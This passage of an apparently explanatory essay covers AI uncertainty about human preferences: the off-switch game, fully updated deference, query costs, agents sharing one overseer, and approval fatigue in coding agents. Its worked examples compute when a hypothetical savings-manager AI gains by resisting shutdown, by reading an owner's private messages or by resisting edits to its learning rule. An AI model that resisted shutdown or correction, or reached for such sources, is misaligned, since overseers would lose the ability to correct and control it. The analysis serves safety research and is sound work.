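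At a probability of 0.33, the robot still has 0.92 bits of uncertainty, close to the maximum. If a correct block scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, acting on its best guess has an expected score of 0.33. A reliable answer would raise this to 1, so the robot would gain a lot by asking, but the task doesn't let it ask.

The cap applies to one observation. If the human made a second, independent choice of the same kind, the odds for the first shape would double again, from 1:2 to 1:1. But in this task the robot has to place the last block before any such choice. Evidence that arrives too slowly for the robot to use can therefore cause the same mistake as a limited total amount of evidence.

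The proposed remedy is for the robot to assume that the human chooses moves to be informative. A human who wants the second shape loses nothing by putting the first block on top, since the order of the blocks doesn't matter. Putting the first block at the side therefore signals the first shape, and the robot can become certain of that shape from any nonzero prior. This resembles the paperclip game, in which the human made one item of each kind to show that their preference was weak.

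The guarantee holds only if the human is essentially perfect and signaling carries no penalty. The evidence comes from a simulation of this block-building task. With a less rational human, the robot may remain unsure after the first move. If the human puts a block at the side without meaning it as a signal, the robot could become confident about the wrong shape. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* nevertheless argues that this way of interpreting actions gives people more control, because at least one available action will change the robot's mind.

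### Must an uncertain machine value the answer?

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two reasons an AI uncertain about human preferences might still not defer. It might not value learning, and even if it did, it might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

The first objection is that the game assumes a particular kind of agent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to the standard result that free information has a non-negative expected value. That result applies to an agent that judges options by their average payoff and expects to use the information well. An agent that makes decisions differently may place no value on the same information.

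For example, suppose an assistant considers only the worst possible outcome of each option. The new energy contract is equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, and the owner judges correctly 90% of the time. Waiting yields 0.4 on average, compared with zero for acting or stopping. But the owner might allow a harmful contract, so the worst outcome of waiting is −1, the same as for acting. The assistant therefore turns itself off, which has a worst outcome of zero. This makes it useless but not dangerous. An assistant could be more dangerous if it saw the owner's veto as unrelated to the contract's value. It would then gain nothing from waiting and would act whenever it expected a benefit.

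This objection has less force when the human never makes mistakes. Waiting is then at least as good as acting or stopping for every possible value of U, so even an assistant that cared only about the worst outcome would have no reason to prefer acting. If the human can make mistakes, waiting turns out worse than acting in some cases, and the assistant's choice depends on how it weighs those cases against the benefits of waiting.

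The second objection applies even to an agent that values information in the standard way. If an owner approves a contract after reading only a summary, their approval may reflect the summary and not their considered preferences. In the example with a mean and standard deviation of 1, suppose the owner sometimes answers at random because they haven't read the contract. The assistant stops waiting for the owner's decision if it thinks this happens more than one time in seven. The owner's limited attention, which leaves the assistant uncertain about their values, can therefore also give it a reason to ignore their decision.

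Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already accepted part of this point, since their conclusion requires the human to be good at choosing what they prefer. On that reading, Neth's second objection limits where the theorem applies but doesn't contradict it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledged that the human's use of the off switch is the only source of information about U in their game. A robot that could learn about U in another way might disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

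## Fully updated deference and the speed of learning

A system that runs for months or years can learn about its owner in ways that the off-switch game leaves out, so it may have less reason to accept a shutdown. The Arbital article *Problem of fully updated deference* argues that once a system has learned all it can from people, it has no further reason to defer to them. If the system can predict that this will happen, it may stop deferring long before then.

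### The sixth option

Arbital's argument begins with a system that considers three utility functions equally likely to be right. A utility function here does the same job as a reward function. No outcome is close to ideal under all three. The system starts to act on the first function, then sees its programmers approaching the shutdown button. It believes that they know which function is right, so it rules out the first and gives the other two a probability of one half each.

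The system could carry on regardless, switch to the second function, switch to the third, pursue a compromise between those two, or shut down and leave matters to the humans. Shutting down beats the compromise if:

½ U₂(compromise) + ½ U₃(compromise) < ½ U₂(what humans do if U₂ is right) + ½ U₃(what humans do if U₃ is right)

The humans can be much less capable than the system and still do better in this comparison, because they know what to aim for and the system has to hedge. Suppose whatever is good under one function is worthless under the other. A system that guesses, or splits its effort evenly, gets half the possible value on average, so the humans only have to achieve more than half. With a thousand equally likely functions, they would only have to achieve more than a thousandth. Arbital allows for exceptions, such as when the two remaining possibilities are paperclips and staples.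 A universe filled with half of each would probably score better on average than anything humans would do.

Arbital then adds a sixth option, in which the system avoids the shutdown, gathers as much evidence as possible about the right function, and acts on the result. This removes the humans' advantage, which was knowing something the system didn't. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The AI doesn't know the colour, but it only has to ask people. If they say red, it can make red paperclips and disregard everything else they want.

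### Acting now on what it will learn later

This can affect a system's behaviour before it finishes learning. The system can predict that it will know more later, and that being switched off would prevent it from using that knowledge. It can't predict which function it will come to favour, because a Bayesian that expected to move towards one function would already have done so.

Arbital further argues that if we can predict that the system would want to run things without human interference once it had seen all the evidence, a sufficiently intelligent system can predict this too. It would then be as hard to correct at the start as a system with a fixed goal. It would also have an incentive to resist programmers' attempts to edit its learning rule, since a new rule would lead it to a different final goal.

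A system can reason this way without being hostile or wanting to survive. It only has to choose the act with the highest expected utility. Benavoli and colleagues point out that this rule requires the system to bypass a shutdown instruction if doing so to finish a task has higher utility.

### Uncertainty that no observation can resolve

A designer might try to remove the sixth option by making the system believe that it can't find out which function is right. Arbital argues that this undermines the original case for deference. The system defers because it expects humans to act differently depending on which function is right, so it can learn by watching them. If humans would act the same way whichever function is right, the system learns nothing from watching them. It would then accept their behaviour only if that behaviour were fairly good under every remaining function, and a more capable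 system could probably find something better under all of them.

In the remaining case, nothing the system could observe bears on its uncertainty. Arbital and the off-switch paper agree that a system that can learn nothing more acts as if the probability-weighted average of its candidate functions were its one fixed goal.

Of the two assistants that advised on home insurance, for example, only the second still thought the policies might differ greatly in a way its owner had missed. But it thought either policy equally likely to be the better one, so the average difference was zero for both assistants, and they would make the same choices if neither could learn anything more. The second assistant's doubt was useful only because the assistant could show its owner the flood clause and ask again.

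Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper and is the main defender of assistance games, accepts this in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. He adds that replacing uncertainty with an average is invalid while more evidence about the true objective may still arrive. His proposed machine therefore differs from one with a fixed objective in that it receives information about people's preferences while it is running.

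*utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that designers who want caution should look at how much a system expects to learn, not at how uncertain it is. The post measures expected learning as the mutual information between the reward function and the observations over the next few steps, which is how far the system expects those observations to move its beliefs about the reward function.

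If the owner's values are fixed, this quantity must eventually decline. An assistant that starts with 20 bits of uncertainty can receive at most 200 answers that provide an average of 0.1 bits each. Changing values can sustain it indefinitely, as they did for the assistant whose owner's preferences generated 8.1 bits of new uncertainty a week. Such an assistant always has a reason to keep observing its owner, but it can do so without letting them switch it off.

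### How much a slow channel helps

If learning takes long enough, the sixth option may not be worth the wait. Suppose a more capable assistant manages its owner's savings. The owner wants either a secure income or the largest possible inheritance for their children, and the manager considers these equally likely. Acting on the right goal gains 10 and acting on the wrong one loses 10. If the owner shuts the manager down and takes over, they achieve 4. Each month of delay multiplies the manager's result by 0.9. (These numbers, like the others in this example, are invented.)

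Acting on a guess is worth zero on average, so the manager prefers shutdown to guessing. But if it prevents the shutdown, spends n months learning the goal and then acts, the result is worth:

10 × 0.9ⁿ

That is 4.30 after eight months and 3.87 after nine. The manager therefore resists shutdown if learning takes up to eight months and accepts it if learning takes nine or more.

This limit depends heavily on how patient the manager is. In general, resisting pays if:

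months of learning < ln(10/4) / ln(1/discount factor)

With a monthly discount factor of 0.99, resisting is worthwhile for up to 91 months, or more than seven years. With 0.999, it is worthwhile for up to 915 months, which is longer than most owners would have left to live. A slow channel therefore does little to restrain a patient system.

The manager also doesn't need to be certain before it acts. After one answer that is right 80% of the time, acting is worth 10 × 0.8 − 10 × 0.2 = 6. Even if that answer takes three months to arrive, the result is worth 4.37, which is still more than the 4 from leaving the owner in charge. A poor chance of escaping shutdown doesn't change the comparison, because a failed attempt leaves the owner in charge and still yields 4, so only a penalty for trying would deter the manager.

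Unlike a limit on the rate of feedback, a limit on the total amount could make the manager accept shutdown however patient it was. This would happen if the manager could never learn anything about the goal, but the limit would have to be extremely tight. A manager that doesn't mind the delay prefers acting to shutdown once it is more than 70% sure of the goal, and a single answer that is right 70% of the time carries only 0.12 bits.

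Improving the prospects after shutdown is a more effective way to reduce resistance. The owner might repair the manager and restart it instead of managing the money alone. If the repaired version would achieve 8, the original resists only when learning takes one or two months, or up to 22 months with the higher discount factor of 0.99. This works only if the original expects the repaired version to serve the owner's real goal well.

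Limiting the system's task also helps. Arbital notes that a system whose preferences cover only a particular task may not conflict with humans over anything else. If nothing after six months mattered to the manager, it would gain nothing from seven months of learning, however little it discounted the earlier months.

### The incentive to get round the official channel

Slowing the channel also gives the manager a reason to look for other ways to learn the goal. Suppose learning through approved questions takes nine months, so the manager accepts shutdown and the outcome is worth 4. If it finds another source that would reveal the goal in one month, it could resist shutdown, consult that source and achieve an outcome worth 9, so the source is worth 5 to it.

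| Months to learn through the official channel | Value of resisting and learning that way | Manager's choice | Value of a one-month source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.00 | Resist | 0 |
| 4 | 6.56 | Resist | 2.44 |
| 8 | 4.30 | Resist | 4.70 |
| 9 | 3.87 | Accept shutdown | 5.00 |
| 20 | 1.22 | Accept shutdown | 5.00 |

A designer can't remove both problems by adjusting the speed of the official channel. A faster channel makes other sources less attractive to the manager but gives it more reason to resist shutdown. If the channel is slow enough that the manager accepts shutdown, the manager also has the greatest incentive to use other sources.

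Some other sources are harmless, such as published research on what people usually want from their savings. Others are not, such as the owner's private messages or constant questioning of their relatives. Tampering with the owner's answers is a separate danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in his contribution to Astral Codex Ten, expects a system of this kind to extract all the relevant information from humans and then act without them. The delay example supports his prediction about extracting information only if the faster source exists and the system gains more than it loses by using it. A designer who relies on a slow channel therefore has to secure every other source of information about the owner.

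### Does the fault lie in the prior?

The savings manager resists because it expects to do better for its owner than the owner could do alone, and it is right if its beliefs are sound. The owner would get 9 instead of 4 from a manager that learned their goal in a month, so an owner who knew this would want the manager to stay on. Resistance harms the owner only when the manager's beliefs are unsound, most obviously when its prior gives the owner's real goal a probability of zero.

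Russell makes this objection in the exchange published on Astral Codex Ten. He argues that a machine could be certain of a terrible goal only if its prior allowed no possibility except that people want paperclips in one of three colours. He also rejects the idea that the sixth option, "keep observing", escapes the off-switch argument, because it is one more action that the machine can propose to the human. If the action is certain to be harmless, there is nothing to worry about, and if it isn't, the machine should let the human decide.

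Yudkowsky replies that a machine stops exploring when further evidence is no longer worth the effort of finding it, which can happen well before the machine is certain. The machine can foresee that moment and protect itself in advance. He worries that any learning rule people currently know how to write would leave the machine, at that moment, with an average goal far from what humans value.

Both arguments are valid on their own assumptions. If the owner never makes mistakes and the manager knows it, the owner will reach for the switch only when continuing would be worse, so the manager should comply. The manager overrides the owner only if it believes the owner has misjudged the situation. An owner who doesn't know how quickly the manager can learn might well misjudge it. But a manager whose list of possible goals omits the real one will also conclude that the owner has misjudged the situation,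 even when the owner is right.

The result depends on the manager's prior. Suppose the owner might want neither a secure income nor a large inheritance. In that case, acting on either goal would lose 10, the owner alone would still achieve 4, and nothing the manager can learn would reveal that both goals are wrong. If the manager gives this possibility a probability of q, resisting and learning for one month is worth 9 × (1 − 2q), so shutdown is better once q exceeds 28%.

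Suppose q starts at 1%, and the owner reaches for the switch 90% of the time if both goals are wrong and 1% of the time otherwise. Seeing the owner reach for it raises q to 48%, and the manager accepts shutdown. If q starts at one in a million, the same observation raises it to only about one in 11,000, and the manager resists. If q starts at zero, no evidence can raise it.

Small probabilities can recover with enough evidence. Three independent events as telling as the first would raise the probability of the one-in-a-million manager above 28%. A well-designed learner might also treat a series of almost impossible events as a sign that its list of candidates was incomplete, and look for new ones. This goes beyond Bayes' rule, which only redistributes probability among candidates already on the list.

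*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) adds that a request to shut down can matter in itself. It treats human interference as a credible signal that changes an agent's beliefs about what will happen if it carries on. It also argues that an agent that cares about respecting human preferences will probably care whether it evades an order that expresses them. If being overruled were itself worth −6 to the owner, resisting would be worth at most 9 − 6 = 3, and the manager would accept shutdown even with a fast channel. Full knowledge of the owner's values wouldn't remove this reason to comply. But the manager still has to learn how much the owner minds being overruled, and a faulty prior could exclude the correct value.

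### A complete prior doesn't bring back the off switch

Correcting the prior makes resistance less dangerous, but it doesn't make the system accept shutdown. In the last example, the manager deferred only because it couldn't learn what the missing goal was. If the third goal were on its list and one month of learning would identify it, the sixth option would again be worth 9. A commenter on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* accepts this outcome and calls such a system "aligned but not corrigible", meaning it would pursue the right goal but not let people stop or change it.

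That result is reasonable for someone who is confident in the prior, but less reassuring to a designer who wanted the off switch to protect against mistakes in the prior. Arbital's argument shows that even if the AI is uncertain about human values, designers still have to do the hard part of value learning, which is to write a procedure that would reach an acceptable answer if it had all the evidence.

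Russell's account includes a version of this condition. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, his guarantee that a robot will benefit people depends on assumptions about the "support and bias" of its prior. The support is the set of reward functions to which the prior gives nonzero probability. His broader claim there that the robot will in general defer to human control is harder to defend, because its reason to defer weakens as it has less left to learn.

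*Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”*, a review of Russell's 2019 book on assistance games, raises the concern that the approach requires designers to get several components right enough. A machine needs a good model of people's mistakes and has to work out their beliefs while learning their preferences. An error in any of these could lead it to a confident wrong answer. This is a long-run form of Neth's objection that a machine may not learn what people actually prefer.

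Russell doesn't think the prior has to be perfect. He argues that even if it excludes the true function, it may include one that delivers at least 99.9% of the possible value, which would probably be far better than people could achieve unaided. Findings on slightly wrong models of human behaviour are mixed, so it remains an open question whether an almost-correct prior leads to an almost-correct result.

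### If full updating is a long way off

Uncertainty could still keep a machine cautious and easy to correct throughout the period that matters, because a machine with a lot left to learn gains a lot from human answers. But as the savings manager example shows, a distant end to learning makes a system accept shutdown only if the system doesn't plan that far ahead, discounts the future heavily, or has a task that ends before then.

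More hopefully, research into how people think and make mistakes might keep pace with AI. Designers would then always have a prior good enough that they would be content to let current machines act on their best guess. No prior would have to be right for every future machine, because a better one would replace it in time. This seems most plausible if the method is needed only briefly, or if AI systems do much of the research themselves. Machines would also have to accept the new prior and, by Arbital's argument, they would have a reason to resist it.

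Designers could reduce that risk by doing the learning first. If they have a prior that lets a system learn human preferences, they can start with a system too weak to prevent a shutdown, inspect what it has learned, and only then use the result in a more powerful one. A slow channel makes this stage longer but not necessarily impractical, since even the assistance game with 10⁴⁰⁰ reward settings needed less than a day of perfect answers. But people can't easily inspect what they don't understand about themselves, so this doesn't help with errors that both the designers and the system would miss.

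### Leaving some uncertainty in place on purpose

Another approach is to stop looking for a single final answer. On this view, some human values have no precise boundary, just as there is no exact number of grains that makes a heap. The system would deliberately keep its goal fuzzy even after learning everything about the universe and the human brain, and would act in ways that are reasonably good under every plausible version of that goal.

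This protects against maximising the wrong thing, but it doesn't make the system defer to people, because the system still acts on a fixed mixture of goals. It also wastes resources on values that people might have had but don't. Suppose the system divides its resources equally between two plausible goals, only one of which is right. If value is proportional to resources, people get half the value they could have had. If value grows with the square root of resources, so that each extra unit matters less than the last, they get 71%.

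Under the square-root assumption, dividing the resources equally between two plausible goals is better than relying on a learning procedure that has more than a 29% chance of settling on the wrong one. With ten plausible goals, an equal division achieves only 32% of each goal's maximum value, so it is better only if the procedure's chance of error exceeds 68%.

The larger difficulty arises if people later work out what they want. They would then have a reason to switch the system off or change its mixture of goals, and the system would have a reason to stop them from working it out. A fuzzy goal can limit the damage from a mistake, but people would still need some other way to ensure the off switch works.

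## Paying for each question, and many agents sharing one person

Answering questions takes up a person's time, and a household assistant that serves its owner well should count that time as a reason not to ask. It will eventually stop asking, even if the owner would have kept answering. The assistant itself then limits how much it learns, whereas a slow channel or a query budget sets that limit from outside.

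### When the next answer isn't worth asking for

The standard rule is to ask only while the value of information exceeds the cost of asking. Take the owner whose hour is worth either £10 or £30, so that the right choice between a £20 delivery and a trip to the shop is £10 better than the wrong one. The owner gives the fitting answer 80% of the time, with independent errors, and each question costs them 50p worth of bother. (The numbers in the household examples are again invented.)

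At even odds, the assistant would choose wrongly half the time, for an expected loss of £5. One answer cuts the chance of a mistake to 20% and the expected loss to £2. The answer is therefore worth £3, and the assistant asks.

A second answer is worth nothing by itself. If it agrees with the first, the assistant does what it would have done anyway. If it disagrees, the odds return to even and neither option looks better. Averaged over both cases, the expected loss is still £2. An assistant that considers only the next answer therefore stops asking after the first, with 0.72 bits of uncertainty left about which reward function is true.

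That is too early, because the second answer has a 32% chance of disagreeing with the first, and a third answer would then be worth £3. The best plan is to keep asking until one reply leads the other by two. This takes about 1.9 more questions on average, costs 97p, and reduces the expected loss from £2 to 59p.

The assistant that follows this plan also stops asking while it is unsure. It still has a 6% chance of being wrong about its owner, which is 0.32 bits of uncertainty, but another question would cost more than it saved. With higher stakes, it asks more questions but still stops before it is certain. If one decision settled the deliveries for 52 weeks, the assistant would keep asking until one answer was five replies ahead of the other, which gives odds of 1,024 to one.

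### Agents that pay to see their rewards

*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for an agent that acts many times. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent sees a reward after every action. Here it sees the reward only if it asks to, and its score is the total reward, seen or unseen, minus a query cost for each time it asked.

When the agent chooses among options whose average rewards never change, its best strategy is to query for a while and then stop for good. An agent that skips a query reaches the next step with the same information and less time to use it, so a query that wasn't worth making before can't be worth making now. This argument fails if the rewards change. For example, if an owner's preferences occasionally flipped, the assistant would have a reason to start asking again.

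Krueger and colleagues warn of the trap in the delivery example: one more observation rarely changes which option looks best, so a short-sighted agent stops too soon. Their remedy estimates how many queries in a row the agent would need before the second-best option looked as good as the best. The agent keeps paying only if:

query cost × queries needed to change its mind < α × expected loss from committing now

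Here α sets how willing the agent is to query. In simulations of 10,000 steps, this rule never quite beat the best alternative, but it handled different query costs better.

Paying for feedback also makes learning harder, whatever rule the learner uses. In the worst case, an ordinary learner's total loss grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the loss of a learner that pays for each observation grows with the two-thirds power. A hundred times as many steps multiplies the first loss by 10 and the second by about 22. An ordinary learner can tell two nearly equal options apart with little loss, because each try of the slightly worse one loses very little. A learner that pays for observations loses the full query cost each time it looks, however similar the options are.

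The agent can ask fewer questions by ignoring rewards that no decision depends on. Every chess game begins from the same position, so an agent gains nothing by asking what that position is worth. It can also explore how its environment works without asking about any rewards, and only then decide which ones to ask about. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) relates the problem to Bayes-adaptive planning, in which the agent's beliefs are part of its situation and a plan can account for what the agent will learn.

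### Choosing what to ask

A system that has decided to ask still has to choose a question. One popular method picks the question with the largest expected information gain, which is the mutual information between the reply and the reward function:

information gain = entropy of the reply − average entropy of the reply if the reward function were known

The second term removes the unpredictability that comes from the owner, so the method avoids questions the owner would answer at random. Bıyık and colleagues argued that this method needs fewer questions than an earlier one that tried to rule out as many reward functions as possible, and that people find the newer method's questions easier to answer.

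An assistant that prefers easy questions can neglect important ones. Suppose it can ask its owner which brand of tea to buy, which the owner answers correctly 90% of the time, or how much of their savings to risk, which they answer correctly 60% of the time. If each question has two possible answers that the assistant considers equally likely, it gains 0.53 bits from asking about tea and 0.03 bits from asking about savings, so it learns about 18 times as much from the tea question. But if the wrong tea costs the owner £1 and the wrong investment costs £1,000, the answer about tea is worth 40p and the answer about savings is worth £100.

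In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) aimed to identify the best policy, meaning a complete way of behaving, rather than to learn the full reward function. In their opening example, a robot has four moves to collect food for a person and can ask how much the person likes each of four items. Only two routes could be the best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn.

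In the general method, the system draws several reward functions from its posterior and works out a good policy for each. It then finds the two policies whose difference in value it is most uncertain about and asks the question that provides the most information about that difference.

Lindner and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, with a program answering the queries. After 20 queries, a swimming robot fell short of the best possible score by 2.4, compared with 11.8 to 13.3 for the other methods. A four-legged robot fell short by 2.2, compared with 15 to 17.5. The method found better policies without necessarily learning a more accurate reward function overall.

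However, the method needed far more computation, about 40 hours per run in the corridor tasks, compared with two or three for the other methods. In a larger test with 1,400 comparisons per task, it learned faster on average but did worse than asking random questions in a few tasks. Lindner and colleagues also warn that a reward model learned this way may not transfer to other environments. If someone removed a wall and the robot could reach the pear, the reward model would have no information about whether the robot should collect it.

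### Deciding in advance how much to learn

A stopping rule judges each question as it comes. Arumugam and Van Roy developed a different approach, which Arumugam and colleagues survey: the designer states an acceptable loss beforehand, and the system learns only what it needs to stay within it. The simplified problem that it sets out to learn is its learning target. The idea comes from rate-distortion theory, which Shannon created to find how far a message can be compressed if the receiver tolerates some errors. Its central quantity is:

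R(D) = the fewest bits about the truth that keep the expected loss at or below D

Take the assistant with 100 yes-or-no preferences to learn, each starting at even odds, and let the loss be the number it gets wrong.

| Preferences the assistant may get wrong, on average | Bits it needs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 5 | 71 |
| 10 | 53 |
| 20 | 28 |

Allowing the first few errors reduces the information needed more than allowing later ones. If an owner gets one answer in ten wrong, answering each question once supplies 53 bits and leaves about ten mistakes, which matches the table. To get all 100 preferences almost certainly right, the assistant would need at least 189 answers from this owner.

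For a system that learns while it acts, Arumugam and colleagues give this limit on the total loss:

total loss ≤ √(Γ × K × R(D)) + 2K(H + 1)√D

In this formula, D is the expected squared error in the value of actions, K is the number of attempts at the task, H is the number of steps in each attempt, and Γ reflects how much the system loses for each bit it learns. A larger D shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The second term grows faster with K, so a system that will run for years should tolerate less error than one that will run for a week. The system can also choose a new target before each attempt, as its beliefs improve.

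The designer's definition of loss determines what the system may leave out. If loss is measured by the value of the system's actions, the system can ignore facts that don't affect what it does, as the robot ignored the pear. The guarantee holds only on average over the prior, so an owner with unusual values may lose much more than D.

### Several agents and one person

So far the query cost has been a fixed number, but when several agents work for the same person, it depends on which other agents are waiting for an answer. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed the use of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. It found that more than 10% of users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week.

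Recent research applies the value of information to agents like these. Dong and colleagues (2026) weigh the expected benefit of a question against the mental effort of answering it. Suri and colleagues (2026) estimate the value of perfect information about the settings an agent needs to use a tool. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) builds on both papers, among other work, to study agents that compete for one person's attention.

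In their running example, a manager delegates one purchase to each of several agents, and each agent lacks one fact, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. In each period, an agent can search old records for the fact, do work that doesn't depend on it, or wait. It can also send the manager a question and carry on while the question is pending. The manager is available with a fixed probability each period and, when available, answers at most one question. A central controller makes all the decisions and tries to minimise the combined penalty for delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

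An agent with a pending question and no other work should keep searching while the manager is away if:

chance that the next search succeeds × (cost of an answer + delay cost per period / chance that the manager is available) > cost of a search

The bracket contains what a successful search would save. If the manager is available half the time, the expected wait is two periods, so the loss from one period of delay counts twice. Each failed search makes it less likely that the records contain the fact, so eventually the agent should stop searching and wait.

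Wang and colleagues found that agents with useful work left may do better to ask sooner, because the answer can arrive while they work. In one example, adding a single unit of work raises the chance that the manager has to answer from 50% to 75%. Letting an agent withdraw its question if it finds the answer first raises that chance by the same amount, but lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55. A low number of questions is therefore weak evidence that agents are using someone's attention well.

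### How one answer delays another

The best question to answer first can depend on which others are waiting. Wang and colleagues give an example with three purchases, each of which needs a fact. A is the most urgent, but its agent has a 75% chance of finding the fact in the records. B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10% chance. C is the least urgent, and only the manager can supply its fact.

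| Waiting tasks | Expected cost if the manager answers A first | Expected cost if the manager answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 |

With only tasks A and B, the manager should answer A first because it is urgent. Adding C reverses the order. Answering A first will probably make both B and C wait, but if the manager answers B first, A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave the manager free for C. Since nothing about A or B has changed, no system that scores each task separately can get both cases right.

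Solving the whole problem exactly takes too much computation when there are many tasks, so Wang and colleagues put a price on each pair:

price for two tasks = cost when they share one manager − cost if each had its own

When neither agent can find its fact by searching and neither has other work, the price is the smaller of the two delay costs divided by the chance that the manager is available. If the delay costs are 4 and 1 and the manager is available half the time, the less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so the price is 2. The controller estimates each plan's future cost by solving every task separately and adding the prices for all pairs. It then chooses the plan with the lowest estimate. If only the manager can supply the missing facts, this policy's cost is at most twice the minimum.

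The controller usually does much better. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its cost averaged 0.07% above the minimum and was 18% to 31% lower than under three simple rules, such as always asking about the most urgent task. Most of that saving came from planning each task well. A policy that did this but ignored the other agents averaged 1.24% above the minimum. Its worst result was 21% above the minimum, compared with 1.87% when the controller used the prices. The prices matter more when more agents share the manager. In larger simulations, using them lowered the cost by 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48.

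Wang and colleagues also ran a small trial in which language models did the purchasing and a script played the manager. The prices helped most when the manager was available only a quarter of the time and searching was expensive, saving an average of 11.2% compared with the policy that ignored other agents. But the saving varied so much between the ten sets of tasks (a standard deviation of 27 percentage points) that the trial adds little to the evidence from the simulations. When the manager was always available and searching was expensive, the two policies cost exactly the same.

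### If the agents could guess

Wang and colleagues assume that every answer is correct and that agents never act on a guess. Each agent must obtain its missing fact before it can finish, so the uncertainty in the model always falls to zero eventually, however heavily asking is penalized. They leave guessing to future work. A household assistant, for example, can order tea without knowing which brand its owner likes. If agents can guess in this way, sharing an owner with other agents would affect how much each one learns.

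Suppose the assistant is 90% sure what its owner wants, and a mistake would lose £10, so a reliable answer is worth £1. The bother of answering costs the owner 50p. The owner is available half the time, and each period of waiting costs 10p per task. If no other agent is waiting, asking costs 70p, made up of 50p for the bother and 20p for the expected wait, so the assistant asks. By the formula above, each equally urgent question from another agent adds 20p. With two others waiting, asking costs £1.10, so the assistant guesses.

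The agent's beliefs about the owner and the harm from a mistake are the same in both cases. The agent decides without the owner only because the owner is busy with other agents, which may be asking about trivial things unless the controller also compares the value of the answers to their questions.

### What a yes is worth when people nearly always say yes

Deployed agents put the assumption of correct answers under strain. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked its users to approve each command or file change by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests. A yes-or-no reply can't provide more information than its own entropy, which at that rate is:

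0.93 × log₂(1/0.93) + 0.07 × log₂(1/0.07) ≈ 0.37 bits

Some requests are less predictable than others, but accounting for this can only lower the average. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a newer approval rate of 97%. Users are much more critical of plans, which describe what Claude Code intends to do.

| What the user is judging | Share refused | Most information per reply (bits) |
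|---|---|---|
| Permission request, earlier figure | 7% | 0.37 |
| Permission request, August 2026 | 3% | 0.19 |
| Plan | 39% | 0.96 |

One reply about a plan can therefore carry as much information as five replies to permission requests, although a plan takes longer to read.

These figures are maximums, and a user who clicks "approve" without reading provides no information. A high approval rate doesn't prove that this is happening, since most commands are probably safe. Better evidence comes from a study for which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

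If people approve 97% of ordinary requests and 86% of dangerous ones, an approval lowers the odds that a command is dangerous by only about 11%. After 50 requests, an approval lowers those odds by about 2%. This calculation is rough because it combines data from real users with data from testers, who were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic also published the results to support changing the default from asking the user to running an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands.

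Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agent designs wear down the people who are supposed to supervise them. Users have to pursue their own goals while judging the safety of each step, and the agent produces plans, tool calls and messages faster than anyone can review them. Mitchell and colleagues expect the damage to grow over time, because people who rely on automation lose practice in the skills they need when it fails. This longer-term claim is less certain than the decline within a session, because it is based mainly on studies of other kinds of automation and on developers' own accounts.

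If Mitchell and colleagues are right, each question can make later answers less reliable, an effect that neither Krueger's fixed fee nor Wang's perfect manager accounts for. But asking very little isn't a complete solution, because they also argue that people who rarely need to intervene lose the ability to do it well. They recommend deliberate pauses at important points, rotating the people who supervise, and training them to recognise fatigue.

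### Questions that the agent chooses to ask

An agent may ask for permission even when it is sure what the user wants, so clarifying questions are closer to the rule of asking when an answer is worth the burden of asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped work, the most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

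This is what we would expect from an agent that asks more when it is less certain. It doesn't show that the agent asks the right questions, and Anthropic notes that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessarily.

Users also give feedback without waiting for a question. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rises to over 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience. Yet experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That would make better use of a person's attention, because they would speak up mainly when something was wrong. But the agent can treat silence as approval only if the person is watching.

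### Rare but serious questions

A correct calculation of the value of information includes rare dangers. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that a member of the household has a severe nut allergy, and a reaction would be as bad as losing £100,000. A reliable answer is then worth £100, far more than the 50p it costs to ask. But if the assistant wrongly puts the chance at one in a million, the answer seems to be worth only 10p, so the assistant never asks. It may then not discover its mistake until someone falls ill, because asking was the easiest way to find out.

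The other methods offer even less protection. A one-in-a-thousand possibility contains only 0.011 bits of uncertainty, so a system that maximises information gain would ask about tea first. A learning target that counts how many preferences are wrong would treat the allergy and the tea as equally important. Weighting errors by the harm they do would solve this, but only for dangers the designer has thought of.

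Many dangers may also be too unlikely to ask about individually. If the assistant can think of a thousand, and an answer about each is worth 10p, asking about them separately at 50p a question would cost £500 to save £100. One open question, such as whether anything in the shopping could seriously harm someone in the house, also costs 50p and might be worth nearly the whole £100 if the owner remembers what matters. The assistant should ask it early, before routine requests make the owner less attentive.

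## Asking for help before irreversible actions

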